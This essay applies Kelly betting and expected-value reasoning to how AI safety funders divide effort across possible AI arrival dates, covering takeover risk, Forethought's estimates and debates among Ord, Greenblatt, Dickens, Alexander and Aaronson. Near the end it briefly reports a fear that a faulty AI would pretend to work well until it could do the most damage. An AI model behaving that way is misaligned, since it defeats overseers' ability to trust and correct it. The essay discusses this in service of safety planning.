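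The proportional rule still holds here, but it applies to everyone's combined effort. Others have put 4%, 16% and 80% of their 2,500 units into the early, middle and late periods, far from the proportional split of 25/35/40. A small funder therefore does the most good by adding to whichever period is furthest below its share. Giving more importance to late arrival doesn't easily reverse this. If success in the late period mattered four times as much as in the early one, and success in the middle period twice as much, the small funder's best split would be 58/42/0.

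She also has to predict what other funders will do. Suppose ten funders with 100 units each make the same calculation and all choose the early period. Together they overshoot, because their best joint plan would have been about 525 units for the early period and 475 for the middle. The r_i in the formula must therefore include the effort of anyone about to respond to the same argument.

Productivity no longer cancels out once others are contributing. If the funder's early work is twice as productive, her term becomes ln(r_i + 2x_i), and her first unit is worth twice as much as before.

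A post on the blog Multiplier weights the periods in which AI might arrive, for someone considering a master's degree. It starts with one researcher's probabilities for when the important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then triples the weight of the first period and cuts the last to a third, partly because early arrival would leave fewer people working on the problem. The resulting weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The post warns that these multipliers may be totally wrong. Still, the method suits a career choice, since one person can't do much to change how neglected a period is. It suits dividing a whole field's effort less well, because the early period becomes less neglected as people move into it.

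Other people's work can also change the argument about S-shaped returns. If a period needs 80 units for an even chance of success and already has 40 from others, even a small contribution falls on the steep part of the curve.

### Work that helps in more than one period

Safety work aimed at one arrival period may still be useful in another, whereas a gambler loses what she staked on the losing horses. Forethought suggests that research aimed at early arrival builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Research aimed at later arrival may also help if AI comes early. According to the post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, even a badly incomplete agenda could then be useful, because people could direct AI systems to finish it.

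We can see how much this matters in a simpler case that ignores others' effort and again assumes logarithmic returns and equal importance. We also assume that a fixed fraction of each unit of effort counts towards every later period, or towards every earlier one.

| Carry-over | Within 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| A quarter, to later periods | 44 | 36 | 20 |
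| Half, to later periods | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| A tenth, to earlier periods | 17 | 34 | 49 |
| A quarter, to earlier periods | 0 | 29 | 71 |

Even a small fraction of work carrying over between periods shifts the split a lot, and the direction of carry-over matters as much as its size. Much early work will probably carry over to later periods, because people and their skills remain after a predicted date passes, even if particular plans no longer apply. But Forethought cautions that postponing long-timeline work can have serious drawbacks, and a funder can't produce twenty years of training or field-building at the last minute.

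Carry-over to earlier periods depends on more things going right. Commenters on the post about long-horizon research object that AI companies would control most of the computing power and might ignore an unpopular agenda, and that the AI finishing the work might not be trustworthy. One commenter guesses that short timelines make such research a tenth as useful. This roughly matches the table's "tenth" row, where short-timeline work keeps 17 units. Others' effort can also outweigh this carry-over. With the earlier figures of 100, 400 and 2,000 units, the funder should still put everything into the early period even if a quarter of later-period work counted towards it.

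Some work is useful whenever AI arrives, as work on US government policy may be. It is like the cash a gambler doesn't bet, which keeps its value whichever horse wins. *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) treats this cash as a small stake on every horse, which the gambler tops up on the horses whose chances are high relative to their price. The same method works for safety effort. A funder who splits one unit of specialised work equally among the three periods adds a third of a unit to each, so a unit of all-purpose work is worth funding if it counts for more than a third of a unit in every period.

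The change at that threshold is abrupt. If all-purpose work counts for slightly less than a third, it should get none of the 100 units. If it counts for 0.35, it should get 83, with 6 going to the middle period and 11 to the late one. At 0.4 it should get all 100. Real projects vary too much for the switch to be this sharp, but work that is moderately useful on any timeline can easily be better than a mix of specialised projects.

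### The case for logarithmic returns

The match between Kelly's split and expected value depends on returns being logarithmic, and Cotton-Barratt says this assumption does "quite a bit of work" in his own models. The argument for it begins with ignorance. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, that some unknown amount of effort would solve. People often can't say even to within a factor of ten how much effort that is. The essay proposes treating every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain the answer. If the least plausible difficulty is m and the greatest is M, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is

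ln(z/m) / ln(M/m).

If a problem might need anywhere from 10 to 10,000 units of effort, that range spans about ten doublings. If each doubling is equally likely to solve the problem, 20 units give a 10% chance of success and 40 units give 20%.

This can't hold at every scale. A logarithm falls without limit as effort approaches zero, so the proportional rule gives some effort to every period with any chance, however small. In the essay's model, effort below m achieves nothing. If the range were 50 to 50,000 units, no part of a 25/35/40 split would reach the minimum, and the funder would have no chance of success in any period. Putting all 100 units on one period would give a 10% chance of success if AI arrived in that period. A funder whose budget is small compared with the problem, and who has no help from others, should therefore concentrate its effort.

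Knowing more about a problem can also change the curve. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, one reader calls the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior". In his example, raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have been enough to develop and distribute one, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference. The post gives clearing a pile of rubbish as an example of linear returns. Some short-timeline work, such as drafting a company's rules for halting a training run, is familiar enough that people can estimate its size. The ignorance prior fits foundational research much better, so the returns may follow different curves in different periods.

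A second argument, from an essay by Cotton-Barratt, concerns whole research fields. He imagines many separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in effort yields about the same benefit. The result roughly holds even if they can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 reduced the value of another unit of effort by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

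Historical evidence gives moderate support to logarithmic returns. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while scientific resources grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. US drug approvals show a similar pattern. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the idea on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and found that it held except in a discipline's early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. AI safety is a young field, so 18/36/46 may be a better starting point than 25/35/40. However, the study counted first-rate contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that this is a good measure of progress.

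Language models provide a more controlled comparison, because researchers can count a model's attempts exactly. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the share of problems that models solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Each model in a family needed roughly the same multiple of attempts to raise that share from one level to another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain the usual shape of the curve relating this share to the number of attempts. The chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially on a single problem with a fixed success rate, but when averaged over problems of widely varying difficulty, it shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, n^(−α).

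When α is small, this is close to logarithmic over a long range. At α = 0.1, each doubling removes about 7% of the remaining failures, and the best split of the 100 units is 26/35/39. At α = 1 it is 29/34/37, as in the first row of the earlier table. But these curves count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Bay and Yearick find that when nobody can check the answers and the model has to choose the most common one, the gains stop within a few dozen attempts. Safety researchers often lack a reliable check, so more effort may produce a solution that nobody can recognise.

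Across these smooth returns curves, from the square root to 1/x, the early period's share stays between 18 and 29 units. It ranged from 0 to 100 in the examples with others' effort and carry-over, so a funder will usually gain more by estimating those two factors than by refining the returns curve.

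## What expected-value comparisons say about short and long timelines

The expected value of preparing for AI to arrive on a particular date is the probability of that date multiplied by leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then. Forecasters revise the probabilities every few months. Leverage gets much less attention, and the few people who have estimated it warn against relying too heavily on their estimates.

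### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for AI to arrive soon (within 20 years) with preparing for it to arrive later (in the five decades after that). At the time, he could say that almost everyone thought later arrival much more likely. His early period runs to 2035, and most of the probability in Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast falls within that period.

One of his models treats the amount of work that other people will do as fixed. Write S for the problem of making AI safe if it comes soon, and L for the same problem if it comes later. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a unit of work on S relative to a unit on L is

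v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is the total work it will receive before the deadline. Relevance favours work on short timelines, because researchers have a better idea of what will be useful soon than of what will be useful in forty years.

His other model assumes that work attracts more work. If people have done h units on a problem so far and the total grows at a rate g, it reaches h × e^(gT) after T years. Adding a small amount Δ today makes the total larger by a factor of 1 + Δ/h at every later date, which adds about Δ/h to its logarithm. The date drops out, leaving

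v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of the four ratios:

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the medians, the fixed-effort model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work on later arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often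 better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concluded, less firmly, that the field should probably do more to prepare for early arrival.

These results rest on very few estimates. Eight people estimated the probability ratio, after a discussion, and only five estimated each of the other factors. In the fixed-effort model, multiplying all the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying all the highest gives 153. Probably nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt notes that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He also left out a factor for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty, because he thought it would rarely be large. He thought it might reach 2, enough to reverse the growth model's result.

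The fixed-effort model is also sensitive to uncertainty about how much work others will do. As Cotton-Barratt points out, the formula needs the average of 1/r. Suppose a problem that arrives early would receive 100 units of work in total, and one that arrives late would receive either 200 or 1,800, with equal probability. The late average is 1,000, which matches the median ratio of 10. But the average of 1/200 and 1/1,800 is 1/360, so the correct ratio is 3.6, and the advantage of early work falls from 3.3 to about 1.2. Extra work on late arrival is worth most if few other people work on it, and a simple average of total work gives that case too little weight.

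Under the growth model, whether early or late work is more valuable today depends on how the field has divided its past work between early and late arrival, which nobody seems to have measured. If three times as much had still gone into late arrival, early work would be more valuable if early arrival was more than a third as likely as late arrival. In the running example, it is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63 times, as likely. But the division of past work has changed too. If people have by now done twice as much work on early arrival as on late, a unit of early work is worth 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.3, times as much as a unit of late work.

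### How good the future would be without a takeover

Cotton-Barratt counted every averted catastrophe as equally valuable. In Forethought's January 2026 note, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that the future might be much better after some arrival dates than after others, even if humanity avoids an AI takeover in every case. They also made the earlier guesses for full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

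They distinguish two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale from 0 (the value of a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If some project raises these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the gain in expected value is

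P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The term with K₀ is takeover impact and the other is trajectory impact. Reducing takeover risk therefore does more good when the future would be good anyway, and improving the future does more good when takeover is unlikely. Suppose P is 70% and K is 0.27. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.0027, while raising K by 0.01 adds 0.0070. (One of these improvements might be far harder to achieve than the other.)

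To estimate K, the authors assumed that nearly all the value lies in near-best futures, and that any one of four failures would prevent such a future. Each author guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the world had avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above. The figures are for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order.

| Chance of avoiding | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
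| Control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16.0%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Failures of moral reflection, or of compromise between value systems | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| **Resulting value of the future** | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

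Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but 2045 still comes last by her estimates. MacAskill's figures are much lower than hers, mainly because he thinks good enough values are rarer. This difference hardly affects the comparison between dates, which depends on ratios.

Those ratios give a break-even point for work on takeover risk. Suppose a unit of effort would cut the risk by d₁ if full automation came in 2027 and by d₂ if it came in 2035. By Taylor's estimates, the unit does 0.21 × d₁ of good in the 2027 case and 0.27 × d₂ in the 2035 case. The two are equal when d₁/d₂ = 0.27/0.21, or 1.29. MacAskill's estimates put the threshold at 0.068/0.044, or 1.54. Preparing for 2027 therefore has higher leverage than preparing for 2035 only if it would reduce the risk by at least 29% more on Taylor's estimates, or 54% more on MacAskill's. For preparing for 2045 to have higher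 leverage than preparing for 2035, it would have to reduce the risk by 93% more on Taylor's printed figures and 58% more on MacAskill's.

These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. If early arrival has a 25% chance and the middle period 35%, as in the running example, the thresholds for early work rise by a factor of 1.4, to about 1.8 and 2.2. For someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance and the middle period 30%, the thresholds are only 0.8 and 0.9, so that person could favour early work even if it removed slightly less risk per unit.

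It is unclear how much weight the estimates of K deserve. In both Taylor's and MacAskill's numbers, the last two rows, on values and reflection, account for about 85% of the gap between 2027 and 2035, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. The row on extreme concentration of power contributes little, although Forethought says that this risk is the main thing lowering the value of early arrival. (Both authors count milder concentrations of power, such as control by 100 people, under values.) Taylor describes her entries for values and reflection as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

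They had expected the exercise to favour later dates, because a very fast transition seemed chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely China is to lead if AI comes late. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country if full automation comes in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. One reader objected that Forethought hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. Ord offers some reasons in his March essay. Export controls give China a motive to build its own chip industry, and an invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from its largest chip supplier.

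The objection has only a limited effect on the ranking. If the American and Chinese chances stayed at their 2027 levels throughout, Taylor's reasoning would raise the 2045 chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power from 75% to about 89%. The value of the future for 2045 would then be about 0.19, still below her 0.21 for 2027. This is only a partial test, because she also expects Chinese influence to affect whose values prevail.

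Taylor and MacAskill consider their numbers less important than the conceptual point that the calculation should include the value of a future without takeover. The evidence supports this modest view, because the thresholds of 1.29 and 1.54 came from two people who had discussed the question with each other, and either threshold could change considerably.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

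Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably clear the threshold, so those working on takeover risk should concentrate on early arrival. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. If AI comes very soon, there will be a shortage of people, because new projects can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars while they are still hiring and training. If it comes later and progress is slower at the critical point, funders may have a long period when they can pay for controlled AI researchers of roughly human ability. They could employ as many equally skilled copies as they could afford, without having to recruit.

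This difference in advice follows from a difference in productivity, and a calculation shows how large it has to be. Take the running example's probabilities, and suppose as before that other people will supply 100, 400 and 2,000 units for the early, middle and late periods. Suppose also that doubling the total effort removes the same amount of takeover risk in each period, and weight the periods by the authors' values for 2027, 2035 and 2045. A funder with 100 units should then split them like this:

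| Productivity of spending on early arrival | Taylor's values | MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for other periods | 100/0/0 | 90/10/0 |
| Half | 50/50/0 | 21/79/0 |
| A quarter | 0/100/0 | 0/100/0 |

In the top row, the value of the future barely changes the earlier answer of putting everything into early arrival. But if a dollar spent on early arrival buys half as much useful work as a dollar spent on the middle period, the middle period gets at least half the money. A researcher who already knows the systems and people involved is close to the top row. A large foundation that would have to find and train new staff may be nearer the bottom.

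Forethought tentatively advises people doing trajectory work, which aims to improve the future if there is no takeover, to plan for about 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, and takeover is less likely if advanced AI arrives later. Forethought expects more safety research and more general knowledge by then. It also expects slower progress at the critical point, which would let weaker, trusted AI systems help monitor stronger ones. However, current AI may be unusually safe because models learn a lot about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not. Forethought doesn't know whether trajectory work gets easier with time. It expects people to have better ideas about what to do but less influence over the organisations building AI, especially if governments or Chinese companies take the lead.

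Growth in resources is another possible reason for funders to favour long timelines, but it gives a funder more leverage only if her resources grow faster than the field's, or if the money buys something new, such as AI labour. Forethought cites growth of 10 to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, those rates would multiply the community's resources by between 2.1 and 6. Under logarithmic returns, however, the value of a funder's contribution depends on its size relative to the total. If her money and everyone else's effort both triple, her contribution is worth the same as before.

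### Risk, predictability and time to prepare

Several other arguments about leverage are harder to quantify. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists four reasons to focus on shorter timelines, including neglectedness, and five to focus on longer ones, including the value of a better future, with the same caveat about China that Forethought makes.

Two of his reasons come from the same curve, though they look like opposites. One, which he calls "firefighting", is that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should focus on that case. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI arrives within 3 years, 10% if it arrives in 3 to 10 years and 5% if it arrives later. With the running example's probabilities, the total risk is 13%, and 58% of it comes from early arrival, which has only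 a 25% chance.

He calls the other "playing to your outs", after the card player who assumes the cards she needs are still to come, because otherwise she has already lost. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may conclude that humanity survives mainly if AI comes late, and that effort should go to the cases where it could still change the outcome.

Delaney mentions the logistic success curve, on which effort matters most when the chance of success is near one half. The effect of a little more effort is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. With a 30% risk early and a 5% risk late, P(1 − P) is 0.21 early and about 0.05 late, so extra effort has more than four times as much effect early. If the risk is instead 99% early and 70% late, P(1 − P) is about 0.01 early and 0.21 late, so extra effort has 21 times as much effect late. Higher risk in the early period can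 therefore favour either early or late work. Higher early risk favours early work for someone whose estimate of takeover risk is closer to Christiano's 10% than to 99%.

Predictability also favours work on short timelines. People can plan in detail for AI that arrives in 2028, because the companies, the methods and the US president will probably be much the same as now. Ord observes that the main technology behind today's language models was only about nine years old when he wrote, so someone planning for 2035 should expect comparable changes. For regulation, however, knowing who will be in power may be a reason for pessimism about early arrival. Delaney suggests that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt safety regulation, advocates may do better by assuming that they have longer.

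Longer timelines give people time to become more useful. Many in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Some work also has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating certain international agreements. People often suggest doing short-timeline work now and leaving long-timeline work for later, if timelines turn out to be long. This is therefore sound only for tasks that would take the same effort whenever they began.

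Delaney finds the case for shorter timelines slightly stronger and proposes focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Kokotajlo's 30th percentile in March was about 2028. In the running example, it is about four years away if the middle period's probability is spread evenly. Delaney acknowledges that planning around a single date is a simplification, because in theory each action should be judged by what it would achieve on every possible date. In the running example, a project that pays off in six years would miss the four-year target but still have a 60% chance of paying off before AI arrives.

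### Is the field already betting on early arrival?

In his March essay, Ord says he thinks governments, universities and civil society should do much more to prepare for early arrival. But he believes that people already working on AI safety are hedging strongly against it, and he sees some risk that they are actually betting on it. He can't be sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing, but he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones.

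Ord's case for slower projects rests on a comparison of expected values. If there is a chance q that AI will arrive before a project pays off and make it worthless, the project must be more than 1/(1 − q) times as good as a quick alternative. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a five-year project must be more than 1.25 times as good. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, he allows that the loss could be 50%, which raises the requirement to more than twice as good. He also points out that some long projects have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. A project with ten times the impact would still be the better choice if it had an 80% chance of arriving too late.

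Ord's examples may overstate how common such multipliers are. One is Giving What We Can, the organisation he launched with MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, but Ord chose the example knowing it had succeeded, and most new organisations do far less well. If one attempt in ten achieves ten times as much as the quick alternative and the other nine achieve nothing, the average attempt only matches that alternative, and even a 20% chance of being too late makes it the worse choice. Ord's general estimate is more restrained. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account.

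In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought most people in the field should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought short timelines offer more leverage, because they are more neglected and riskier, and because people think more practically about a situation close to their own. He expected short-timeline work to transfer well if AI took longer, and better than long-timeline work would transfer if AI came sooner.

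Greenblatt's position depends heavily on transfer. If he is right about it, the earlier calculations on carry-over support him. When half of each unit of effort also counts towards every later period, the early period's share rises from 25 units to 83. But short-timeline work might also do harm if AI comes late. Another commenter complained that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced models themselves, which pushes the technology forward. If each unit of effort undid a tenth of a unit in every later period, the proportional split would move only from 25/35/40 to 21/34/45. However, this calculation holds the probabilities fixed, so it omits the harm that speeding up AI does by making early arrival more likely.

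Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the field's work should aim at a better future after takeover has been avoided, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He was very uncertain but didn't accept either claim. Forethought tentatively accepts the claim about leverage, so the disagreement here is partly about which problem to work on.

Michael Dickens criticised Ord's essay on different grounds. He agreed that people should plan for a wide range of dates, but denied that the field was hedging well against early ones. In his view, it spends too much on trying to solve alignment and too little on gaining more time, even though alignment is less likely to be solved if AI comes soon. An earlier post, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025), makes a related argument. It lists problems that would remain even if AI did what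 its makers intended, such as misuse, the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass unemployment. Most research agendas on these problems assume that the answer is more research. In his comment, Dickens said he had seen almost no reports that asked how anyone would solve them on short timelines, and the best answer he knew of was to pause AI development.

Gaining time changes when AI is likely to arrive, so it needs its own comparison. Suppose the takeover risk is 30% if AI arrives in the early period and 15% if it arrives in the middle one. By Taylor's values, the expected value of early arrival is then 0.70 × 0.21 = 0.147, and that of middle arrival is 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.230. Moving one percentage point of probability from early to middle arrival adds about 0.0008. Cutting the takeover risk in the early period from 30% to 29% adds 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.21, or about 0.0005. The delay is therefore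 worth about 1.6 times as much as the risk reduction by Taylor's values, and about 2.5 times as much by MacAskill's. This supports Dickens if the two are about equally hard to achieve, but a delay would require governments or companies to act, and a research group may have much more control over its own results.

Ord and Dickens could both be right about how the field spends its time. Many people may say they are working on short timelines while following research plans that would take ten years to finish. To settle this, someone would have to count projects by when they are likely to produce useful results, an analysis Delaney also suggests. A small funder following the proportional rule would need such a count to find the most neglected period.

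People's feelings about being wrong probably distort the split too. Ord warns against avoiding a long project merely because one would feel foolish if AI arrived first. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2015 that preparing for early arrival can look foolish too. If early arrival has a 1% chance, a researcher who spends twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted them 99 times out of 100, even if it was the right choice. He thought that, on balance, such feelings pushed people away from preparing for early arrival. In 2026, when many safety researchers think AI could transform the world within a few years, the same feelings may well push them towards it.

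Ord would prefer people to specialise, so that somebody prepares for each plausible date and no individual has to prepare for all of them. Delaney agrees, and thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus on very short timelines while high-school students focus on longer ones, even if they all believed the same forecast. A funder who supports both groups still has to choose how much to give each.

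## Where the gambler's position differs from the safety funder's

Kelly thought his results might apply to other economic decisions, as long as people could reinvest their profits and choose how much to put into each option. His argument also assumes that the game never ends, that the gambler can't influence the outcomes, and that she plays only for herself. A safety funder meets few of these conditions in full, but parts of the theory hold without them.

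### Transformative AI may arrive only once

A gambler who backs the wrong horse can bet again in the next race, but a funder who prepares for the wrong AI arrival date probably won't get another chance, so Kelly's promise that his bettor will eventually get ahead and stay ahead doesn't help her.

The proportional rule still holds, because under logarithmic returns it gives the highest average chance of success for a single arrival. That result doesn't depend on how the dispute over logarithmic utility is resolved.

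Even if transformative AI arrives only once, the funder can redivide her remaining effort each year until it does. In the running example, if three years pass without it, the chances that it arrives in the middle and late periods become 47% and 53%. She has 75 units left, and the proportional rule splits them 35/40, as she had planned. Deciding again changes the split only if she has learned something. If her forecast has moved to 70% and 30%, she should switch to about 52/23.

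People have already used Kelly betting in arguments about a different AI decision. In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *Should GPT exist?* against shutting down large language models. He recalled the campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s who felt certain they were saving the world from nuclear power. By driving up its cost, he wrote, they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause today's climate crisis.

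The writer Scott Alexander replied the next month in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He agreed about nuclear power, and he thinks science and technology are excellent bets in general, but he objects to the size of the stake. A gambler who can call a coin correctly 75% of the time should bet half her money on each flip, and never all of it. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were partial stakes, because society mostly recovered from them. He argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is staking everything. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, a few people die in accidents and everyone else prospers, but if they try ten things like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone is left is 1 in 1,024.

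The 1 in 1,024 is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, and the even odds are only an illustration. The logarithm matters more when the odds are better. With a 75% chance of winning each gamble, the chance of surviving ten is 5.6%. If each win doubled the value of the world, the expected value would still grow 58-fold, so someone maximising it would keep playing. A Kelly bettor would refuse the first gamble, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

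But a Kelly bettor would also have to refuse a vaccine with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, however many lives it was likely to save. Alexander doesn't want that. He accepts that every technology carries some such risk, and he finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to build AI. Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a finite value for catastrophe, and the Kelly criterion doesn't supply one.

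Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His own might be as high as 0.02. If someone with that limit is weighing expected value, they think the answers would make the future about 2% better, since 0.98 × 1.02 is roughly 1.

One could reply to Alexander that AI research is a long series of small bets, and that civilisation can raise its stake as each one goes well. Raising the stake would be sensible if small failures stayed small and taught people something. Alexander fears that a faulty AI would pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. Early successes would then be poor evidence that the next, larger bet was safe.

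Alexander and Aaronson are discussing how much civilisation should stake on a technology. The safety funder doesn't control that stake. She is deciding what to prepare for while other people build AI, and she could agree with every word of Alexander's essay without learning whether to split her effort 25/35/40 or some other way. (Whether the world will face several dangers in succession is a separate matter, and it affects how much risk the world can afford to take with each.)

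### Successful safety work doesn't refill the budget

Kelly's gambler can add his winnings to his next stake, but a safety funder doesn't get her money back when the research succeeds, even though the world is safer. She is more like the other gambler Kelly describes, who can't reinvest his winnings, so she should maximise expected value. Diminishing returns may still lead her to spread her effort across short and long timelines.

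If the safety funder applied the Kelly criterion literally to her capital, she would hardly ever make a grant. For a grant with a 30% chance of success, the Kelly stake is above zero only if success would bring in more than $3.33 in new donations for every dollar spent. Safety projects aren't meant to raise money, and few raise that much.

Some safety work does compound. A successful project can attract donors and recruits, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, and people who learn to do research can train others. Field-building is the AI safety work most like reinvesting winnings. But the funder doesn't own the growth, and it has to happen before AI arrives. The Kelly criterion fits her endowment better than her grants, because her investments compound until she spends them.

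Kelly's gambler can also move her whole stake from one horse to another between races, at no cost. A funder can't move researchers between projects so easily. Tomasik (2013) points out that charities can't grow instantly and that small organisations need stable funding. If a funder halves a research group's budget when timeline forecasts shorten, the group's best people may have left by the time forecasts lengthen and she doubles it again. The funder should therefore adjust her allocation more slowly than a gambler would, especially when forecasts swing within a year.

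### Spending less can make catastrophe more likely

A gambler goes broke by staking too much, so she can protect herself by staking less. For the world, the danger may be that people spend too little on safety.

This example again assumes that each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the funder never spends 25 of her 100 units and divides the other 75 proportionally, every period gets three quarters of what it would have had. Her contribution to the chance of success falls by about 2 percentage points, whichever arrival date is right. A gambler who stakes less is better off whenever she loses the bet, but this funder is no better off for leaving the money unspent, whatever the arrival date. Copying half-Kelly by spending only 50 units would lower the chance of success by 5 percentage points without giving the world any protection.

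Money that she saves and spends later is different, because it is still a stake on later arrival. Being careful about one date means taking more risk on another, so neither raising nor lowering the early period's share is the cautious choice. If she doubles that share from 25 units to 50 and cuts the others in proportion, her overall chance of success falls by 0.9 percentage points. If she halves it to 12.5 and raises the others, her chance falls by 0.4 percentage points.

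"Bet less" is still sensible advice for avoiding the funder's own ruin, since she can run out of money before the years when it is most useful. It also makes sense for projects that might do harm. Otherwise she can only decide where and when to put her effort, and a gambler's rule about how much to hold back doesn't help with either decision.

### Safety work can change the odds

Kelly's gambler with the private wire bets on baseball games that have already finished, so she can't change who won. Kelly recognised that bettors can change the payouts. When a racetrack pays too much on a horse, people back it until the payout drops. Something similar happens when several funders crowd into a neglected period, and the earlier formula for other people's effort accounts for this. But the probabilities are fixed in both that formula and Kelly's.

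Safety work and advocacy can change when AI arrives. Write p_j for the probability of period j and V_j for the expected value of the future if AI arrives then. The value of a small extra effort is then approximately

Σ p_j × (change in V_j) + Σ V_j × (change in p_j).

The first sum is the good that safety work does with the forecast dates unchanged, and the second is the good or harm it does by changing those dates. The proportional rule uses only the first sum.

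The second sum can easily be larger. In the earlier comparison using Taylor's values, moving one percentage point of probability from early to middle arrival was worth about 1.6 times as much as cutting the early takeover risk by one point. That comparison assumed the advocate knew in which direction her work would shift the probability. Aaronson's example illustrates the danger of assuming this, because the campaigners did change the course of a technology but, on his account, made the world worse. He also allows that the verdict could reverse again, if the extra warming turns out to be all that prevents an ice age.

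If a campaign might move that percentage point in either direction, its value shrinks quickly. An advocate who sees a 60% chance that her campaign will delay AI and a 40% chance that it will hasten AI by the same amount can expect only a fifth of the benefit of a certain delay. Her campaign is worth about a third as much as the one-point cut in risk. She would have to be about 82% sure that it would delay AI for the two to be worth the same.

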